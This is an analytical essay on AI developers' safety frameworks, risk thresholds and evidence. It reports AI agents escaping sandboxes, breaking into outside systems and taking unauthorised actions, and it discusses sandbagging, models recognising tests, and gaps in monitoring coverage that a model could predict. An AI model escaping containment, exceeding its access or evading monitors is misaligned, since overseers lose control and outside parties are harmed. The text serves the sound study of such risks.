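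Anthropic has since reworded CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, as it had said it probably would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists the updated version. Because of the change, readers can't compare a finding of "not crossed" under the new text with one under the old text, so they can't track the danger from model to model.

### The one laboratory trial

The most direct evidence about novices comes from a trial in which they did the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic material. Four people (5.2%) in the language model group completed the series, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only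 group.

It would be easy to conclude that the models were no help, but the trial was too small to show that. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that a trial should have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two groups with success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and the conventional 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

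If the models had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, reliably detecting the change would have taken about 320 people in each group (7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436). The trial had about 76 in each, which gave it only a little better than a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubling. The smallest rise it could reliably have detected was to about 22%, more than three times the rate without AI.

Four successes against five are compatible with anything from a large fall in the success rate to an increase of about 2.8 times. Anthropic happened to regard the risk as acceptable up to that same level of uplift, so the trial could just about have excluded effects above Anthropic's limit, but not a wide range of effects below it.

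Individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. The group with language models did better on four of the five. In cell culture, for instance, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. Small gains could still matter because they can compound. If an attacker is 1.4 times as likely to pass each of three stages, and the gains are independent, the overall chance of success is 2.7 times as high. The completion figures show no such compounding, but nine successes in all are probably too few to reveal it.

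The trial ran in the summer of 2025 with models of the same generation as Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so it is directly relevant to those two ratings, though it neither confirms nor refutes them. It does give a reason to doubt that marks for written work translate into laboratory success. A model of that generation more than doubled the marks for plans, but any effect on completed laboratory work was too small or too uncertain to detect.

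It is poor evidence in either direction for the models of 2026, and no published laboratory trial seems to use them. Part of the problem is time, since Hong and colleagues published about half a year after their participants finished, and by then the companies had moved on to newer models. A trial of 640 people would take longer to organise. Easier tasks would help a little, because success rates near 50% make differences easier to detect. Even so, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to detect a gap like the one in cell culture with the usual power.

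### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Automated AI research should be easier to measure than bioterrorism because it happens inside the company doing the measuring. Zinner describes two ways to reach the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. The second is a doubling of the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. Anthropic compares that pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

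In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to conclude that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and largely overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do the research alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted how much the report depended on material that outsiders could not see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

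METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. That evidence may be good, but Anthropic could not have used it when deciding to release the model. A rating can turn out to be right even if the company had too little reason for it at the time.

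Anthropic responded to the review by preparing changes to the report. It had done something similar in March, when METR (2026) received a revised version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 three weeks after the original. Revising a weak argument is better than defending it, but readers get the corrections after the model is released.

By August the company had moved from asking staff to measuring trends. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR examined the private version of Anthropic's August report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that models had not crossed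 the threshold by mid-July. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, although other factors had played a large part in late 2025.

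| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Less than 2 |
| METR, from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, as thezvi reports it | At least 1.5 |
| METR, from the benchmark index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement in October | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

These estimates are close enough to make a large acceleration credible, but not to determine whether Anthropic has passed a threshold of exactly 2. The result also depends on which models are included. Anterola and colleagues got 2.7 using only a handful of released models. thezvi points out that including Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised an estimate of the kind Anthropic makes from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't repeat that calculation because they don't have the models.

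The index is a proxy too, and it may not measure progress accurately. A doubling of its growth rate means that progress is twice as fast only if a point represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down. METR also limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", whose answers a computer can easily check. Companies can train models on large numbers of such tasks, so progress on them may be faster than on vaguer tasks, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

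Staff estimates of their own productivity are far higher. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had already doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On a straightforward reading, that claim would mean Anthropic could do as well without AI if its employees did everything, including meetings, four times as fast, which Redwood thought very unlikely.

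The polls and the index may contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. The whole project then takes 54% as long as before, so it runs about 1.85 times as fast. An employee could honestly report an enormous gain while the company's progress less than doubled. Productivity surveys are therefore a bad proxy for the pace of research, even if every answer is accurate.

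### Which part of the policy Anthropic activated

In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish-language article. That part is the automated-research threshold, specifically the route that depends on a doubling of progress. Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a document for its coming share sale, that it had met the threshold. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". It did not say that new controls had come into force that day, as "activated" may suggest.

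Anthropic's view changed within about two weeks. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. That version still said that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but Zinner found that the 10 November version no longer included this statement.

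No measurement in the filing shows a doubling. Anthropic relied on its expectations and its overall rate of progress, as the policy allows. A good argument for doing so is that benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going when the company was building the models, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The forecasts were also among the evidence it had kept METR from publishing. Readers therefore can't judge whether the expectation was reasonable.

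Anthropic reworded the threshold twice between February and July 2026, before declaring it crossed. The second revision came at least four months before that declaration, so it was not a last-minute change. A wish to look safe would not explain the revisions either, since a company with that motive would have set the threshold where it could stay below it. Still, because the threshold changed twice in half a year, outsiders have no fixed standard to measure against.

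Others think Anthropic did not need a forecast to meet the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy and wrote that it looked as if the company had already crossed it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with both her view and the opposite one. Because Anthropic relied on what it expected to happen, it did not have to say whether 1.9 was close enough to 2. The determination resembles the precautionary rating of Opus 4 in that respect, but its wording is stronger. Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, whereas in 2025 it had said only that it could not rule this out.

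The redactions also limit what others can conclude. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of runaway AI progress who complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra herself asked for far more and better concrete evidence. Anthropic defends the redactions and has promised to publish its own analysis of the speed-up, including where it stands in relation to its policy.

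### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

A test loses most of its value once models score near the top. If the cut-off is 60% and a model scores 95%, the company can't rule out the ability or tell whether the model is slightly or far past the danger point. Anthropic described its task-based research tests as beginning to saturate in this way in its August report, according to Benzinga. That helps explain why the company now relies on trends and forecasts. An index of many benchmarks stays useful longer than a single test because harder benchmarks can be added, but only as long as people keep writing them. Biology tests have saturated too. High scores on written questions no longer establish how dangerous a model is, and the next useful experiment needs a laboratory and several hundred people.

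A model may also recognise that it is being tested. This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it will sabotage a task when it appears to be unmonitored. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good results are very little evidence of how it will behave in real use. Anthropic lists this as a limitation in its August report and accepts that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

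When a model recognizes that its abilities are being tested, this undermines the result only if the model also has some reason to do badly on purpose, which specialists call sandbagging. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but it lists the possibility as a limitation. A tester can partly check for hidden abilities by briefly training the model on correct answers. A sudden large improvement in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. A score that stays low is less conclusive, because the training may have been too weak to bring the ability out.

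Sandbagging would affect the tests for the two dangers differently. In the planning trial, a model that held back would make its users look less capable, and the company might leave it in a lower tier. In the research case, if every model held back about equally, all the scores would be lower but the growth rate would change little. If newer models held back more than older ones, the measured rate would be too low, and the company could see progress slowing while its models were improving faster than before.

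## How companies argue that the remaining risk is low

A company can release a model in a high risk tier, but to justify the release it has to argue that its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The tier describes how dangerous the model might be without those safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows a High model to be released once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it applied ASL-3 protections to it.

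To argue that the risk of misuse is low, a company has to show that it can block people who try to misuse the model. If the danger is that the model will act against its makers' intentions, the company has to show that this is unlikely, or that someone would notice and stop it in time.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The report covers models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had made a similar argument the year before in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible".

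The feared scenario is that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems uses that access to tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, making a later disaster more likely. This doesn't include honest mistakes. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could do this, such as by sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control.

For each type of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

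*risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × share of that harm the safeguards miss*

Some misalignment is known, because Anthropic has already seen it. The unknown kind could be pervasive, appearing in a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. Anthropic makes eight claims about these factors, some based on measurement, some on past experience and some on judgement:

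| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Measurement |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Past experience, plus judgement about severity |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely | Past experience, plus some measurement |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that is context-dependent | Low, with less confidence | Past experience and judgement |
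| 5. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Measurement of the monitoring, plus judgement |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Judgement |
| 7. The eight routes cover the danger well enough | They do | Judgement |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone causes on purpose | Low | Judgement |

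Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to deliberately get round Anthropic's oversight. According to the AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the evidence that models lack these abilities is that they are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with these abilities might also recognise the tests.

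A training error has also weakened the evidence from written reasoning. If training rewards depend on what a model writes while it thinks, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic tries to prevent this, but found that the reasoning had been visible to the scoring process in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It believes this exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. Anthropic had thought it had removed almost all such leaks.

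Anthropic bases its claim about known misalignment on how its models have behaved. They sometimes break rules to finish a task, but Anthropic has found no sign that they pursue hostile aims of their own. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

To support the third claim, Anthropic argues that earlier models with similar training showed no severe pervasive misalignment, and that when its researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, the results were easy to spot. It also relies on behavioural tests. But the earlier models' clean record is reassuring only if they could not have hidden their misbehaviour, which is what the first claim asserts. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false. The claims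 therefore corroborate one another much less than eight independent findings would.

### Would anyone notice?

The fifth claim depends on repetition. Anthropic expects that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, that many of the attempts would take place where monitors are watching, and that catching one would be enough to stop the rest. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability *p*, its chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is

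*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A monitor that catches 5% of attempts would therefore have a 92% chance of catching at least one of fifty attempts, but only a 40% chance if the model needed just ten. The formula also assumes that each attempt is equally likely to be caught. If a model could tell where it was unmonitored and acted only there, more attempts would not raise the chance of catching it.

Anthropic's automated monitors cover everything in some categories of internal use and well under 1% in others, and staff review about 50 cases a week by hand. The first stage of monitoring raises many false alarms, so a second stage reduces their number about 185-fold, but in two sets of tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. Anthropic concedes that a model that understood its situation well enough could predict some of the gaps in coverage.

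thezvi objects more strongly to the sixth claim. If pervasive misalignment is still unknown, it has already escaped detection, so it is odd to expect the safeguards to stop it. Anthropic does say only that this is "somewhat likely". He also doubts that eight routes are enough. A company that lists eight dangers and prepares for each has shown little about how it would cope with a ninth, as its preparations were designed around the list.

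### What "low" leaves open

thezvi finds no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, and readers could attach very different numbers to such words. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1%, thinks an unhindered misaligned model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and takes "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean 70%. The risk from unknown pervasive misalignment is then 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. Another reader might choose 5%, 50% and 55%, which gives 1.1%, or about 1 in 90. Both are reasonable readings of the same argument.

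Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of recent security incidents, though it said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The new rating therefore reflects a general loss of confidence more than it reflects those arguments. Raising it was probably right, and a company concerned only with its image would have been tempted to keep the "very low" rating.

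For novel biological weapons, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates Anthropic cites range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

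The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. thezvi thinks even the top is too low, partly because weapons programmes and laboratory accidents have been fairly common. The figures seem to describe the whole scenario and not just Claude's contribution, so they do not measure the danger of releasing Claude.

Besides covert capabilities and models' ability to recognize tests, Anthropic admits two main limitations in its misalignment argument. Models' abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as the models grow larger, which would make the good record of earlier models a poor guide. Context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports a related concern, that models may understand how Anthropic monitors them better than its researchers think. Each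 of these problems could undermine a claim on which others depend. METR also reviewed this part of the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but worked only from the company's internal version.

### Filters against weapons

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, automated filters that check conversations and block those that might help someone build a biological weapon. These filters reduce the risk only if they detect dangerous requests and Anthropic runs them on every conversation that needs them.

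The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for about 50,000 people working for contractors who provided feedback on Claude. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these protections, to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that the discovery led Anthropic to revise its rating of the risk from non-novel weapons in February from "very low" to "low".

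Better filters would not have closed this gap. Suppose a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests but runs on only 97% of traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, it blocks about 96% of them. Improving the filter to catch 99.9% would raise this to just under 97%, while running the original filter on all traffic would raise it to 99%. Most dangerous requests probably don't come from paid contractors, so the harm may have been small. Anthropic itself raises the more worrying possibility that it has other gaps it has not found.

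Anthropic tests the filters by having its own testers, and outsiders paid through bug bounty programmes, look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. Anthropic aims for its internal testing to find potential jailbreaks better than all the bounty participants combined. That would be useful because a company can run its own tests continuously and before release. But thezvi concluded from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, so Anthropic's testers could outperform the bounty participants and still be worse than the institute.

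It also would not show how many weaknesses remain. The overlap between the two searches would be more informative. If Anthropic's testers found 40 weaknesses and the bounty hunters found 20, with 10 in common, a standard method for counting wildlife would put the total at about 80 (40 × 20 ÷ 10), of which 30 would still be undiscovered. If only 2 were in common, the estimate would rise to 400. Both estimates would probably be too low, because both groups tend to find the easy weaknesses first.

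Anthropic and thezvi also disagree about which jailbreaks matter. Anthropic focuses on "universal" ones, which work across many questions, because it thinks long-term help from a model adds more risk than a single exchange. Thezvi replies that a group might be stuck on one problem that a single good answer could solve. Anthropic's view seems more plausible for an amateur who needs help at every stage, while thezvi's seems more plausible for a team of trained biologists.

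### The dispute over the nuclear filter

Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that Anthropic's nuclear weapons filter has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, because a language model depends on its training data. The AI Now Institute reports that she considers the company's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theatre.

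Anthropic built the filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists tested Claude and advised on which kinds of questions should cause concern. Anthropic could not easily have worked this out alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The company defends the filter as protection for current models and preparation for more capable ones.

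The agency's involvement is a good reason to think the filter looks for the right things, but it does not answer Khlaaf's objection. A filter could recognise every dangerous question and still prevent no harm if the model had no dangerous answers to give. To show that the filter reduces risk, the agency would have to find that Claude without the filter offers help that public sources do not. It would probably have to keep such a finding secret, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

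Her argument has a gap too, because a model without secret information might still combine public information in a useful way. But OpenAI's 2025 framework gives her some support. It lists nuclear and radiological dangers only as a research category, meaning they did not yet meet its criteria for close tracking, which include being plausible and measurable.

### When OpenAI's agents broke out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

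OpenAI had assumed that the sandbox would hold. It also had no monitoring running on the model that escaped because, as Constantin reported, it had underestimated what the model could do. Companies decide how much protection a model needs by judging how capable it is, so a model they underestimate is more likely both to escape and to go unmonitored. If containment and monitoring each failed one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both would fail together only one time in a hundred, but a single misjudgement of the model can cause both failures.

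The incident is strong evidence against any rating of residual risk that assumes containment will work. It does not show that risk tiers are useless or that the chance of a catastrophe is high. The damage was far below the level that OpenAI calls severe, and a single event is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

In November, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use of models with tools. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new environment. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that these teams have found weaknesses, including some that let them escape the virtual machines meant to isolate them.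 OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language report, adds that OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring system by replaying the records of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. That would have left plenty of time to intervene, but OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident, so detecting it was a fairly easy test.

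A second escape provided better evidence, because this time monitoring worked on an incident that nobody had prepared it for. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake, so containment had failed again. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI responded to the incident by halting work on its most capable models. An 18-minute delay before human review would still be too long if an agent could do serious damage in five minutes.

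Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic emphasises that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. This fits its claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities. But when its researchers changed one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked while acknowledging that real harm was more likely, so mistaking the real world for a simulation can't be the whole explanation.

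The incidents fit less well with the claim that someone would notice. thezvi points out that Anthropic found them only in a later review, prompted by the events at OpenAI, even though the models hid nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the claim is mostly about use inside the company, while these tests ran in an outside environment.

Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs, so the three incidents amount to about one in 47,000. Even at that low rate, a company that runs tests on this scale should expect more incidents unless it fixes the cause. The scope of the rate is also unclear. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office complains that Anthropic has not fully explained which models, tests and dates the review covered, or whether it can confirm that there were no other incidents.

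## What the frameworks commit companies to, and how far they have kept to it

When a company argues that the remaining risk is low, it assumes that it will keep the commitments in its framework to run tests, apply safeguards and hold back certain models. Anyone can read these commitments, but it is much harder to find out whether companies have kept them.

### What the texts promise

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the wording of twelve frameworks as they stood in October 2025. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

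The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them (including setting a risk tolerance), reducing them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

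| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
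| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the frameworks. An earlier version of the study put this figure at 52% and Anthropic's score at 35%. In the current version, the main table gives a combined score of 39% for analysing risks, but a later table gives 28%, which would lower the overall figure to 51%. The 39% figure is more believable. OpenAI alone scores 28% on analysing risks, so a combined score of 28% would mean that no other company did better than OpenAI on any of these criteria, and the study describes several on which Google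 or Meta did.

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, since the older industries had decades to develop the practices behind them. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean it does a third of what is feasible. The combined score of 54% is a fairer comparison, because every passage behind it already exists in some company's published framework. Even so, 24 of the 65 best scores come from companies outside the five the study treats as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company can more easily make an ambitious promise if its models are unlikely to trigger it soon.

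The gaps in governance and risk analysis seem to have different causes. A framework combining the companies' best passages would score 75% on governance, but the median company scores 20%. Risk committees and independent auditors are familiar from banking and aviation, so most AI companies could adopt them but have not. On risk analysis, the combined framework would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do some of the work.

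None of the twelve companies states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. xAI defines severity more precisely than most, as over a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It has no equivalent definition for losing control of a model. No company documents a process for choosing its tolerance or sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

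Eight companies score 0% on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has yet listed, and the other four score 10%. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

Much of the wording leaves the company free to decide later. The strongest promises to halt development score only 50%. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level until it has adequate safeguards, but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so xAI decides both whether the risks meet that description and how to respond.

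Internal auditors are employees who check a company's risk management without being responsible for it. Seven companies score 0% for using them, and Microsoft scores highest, at 50%. Outside audits are somewhat more common. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises one every year. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a review roughly once a year, but it covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

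### What the scores leave out

The study measures companies' written commitments, not their conduct, as its authors acknowledge. xAI scores 75% for its commitments to tell the public about risk, even though it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card), despite a promise to share its test results.

Anthropic is an even clearer example. It has the highest score for safeguards, but that score is based on a policy that was in force while the company's biological weapons filters were off for about 50,000 people working for contractors. Nobody outside the company could have learned this from the policy.

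The study also gives companies credit for having a process without judging how good it is. A company can score well for defining a threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. A company may also score too low because it takes precautions that it never wrote down.

Small differences in the table mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving three of them from 25% to 50% would add just over one point to a company's total, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, or between Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

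The scores are also out of date. Anthropic earned its 34% with version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, and Google has since revised its framework too.

### How the promises changed

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what to look for before it built a model that might reach ASL-4. When the company released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4.

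Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was "outdated", because a revision in October 2024 had turned the levels into sets of safeguards. After publication it added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests of whether a model is getting close to the next level, and the 2025 policy did not include these. Obsolete therefore seems right that Anthropic had dropped part of the promise. The word "quietly" is less fair, since Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its policy page, as the article now acknowledges, though the main list of revisions on that page did not mention it.

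This mattered for Opus 4 because Anthropic announced that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4 protections. If the warning tests had been published in advance, outsiders could have seen how far the model was from needing those protections.

xAI and Google both changed their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to let outside testers try to break its safeguards. The final version, in August, had neither. Where the draft said xAI would notify law enforcement immediately, the final text says it "may". Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI could say that a draft is not a commitment, but it removed the thresholds a month after releasing a model that would have crossed them.

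Google announced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025 under the title *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. This version added coverage of manipulation and said more about misalignment, but it weakened other parts of the text. The previous version had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research, while the new one refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". The previous version said Google "will" update safety cases, and the new one says it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. The new version also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The study found no clear justification for these changes.

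Anthropic made the most important revision in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing, so Anthropic gave up the pledge in the situation where keeping it would set the company back most. Anthropic did publish a long explanation, unlike xAI and Google.

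### Judging risk by what rivals do

Before Anthropic introduced its condition about competitors, several frameworks allowed a company to relax its safeguards if a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. At least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 compared their models with those of competitors in some way, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London.

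OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much risk OpenAI's safeguards could prevent.

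Anthropic's October 2024 clause applied even if the rival was only about to cross a threshold. It did not require Anthropic to stay stricter than the rival. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Under Meta's threshold, a model is critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues compare this to a problem in asbestos law. A man works in five mines, and the dust from any two would be enough to make him ill. Each owner can say that the man would have fallen ill without the dust from that owner's mine, but some courts hold all of them responsible.

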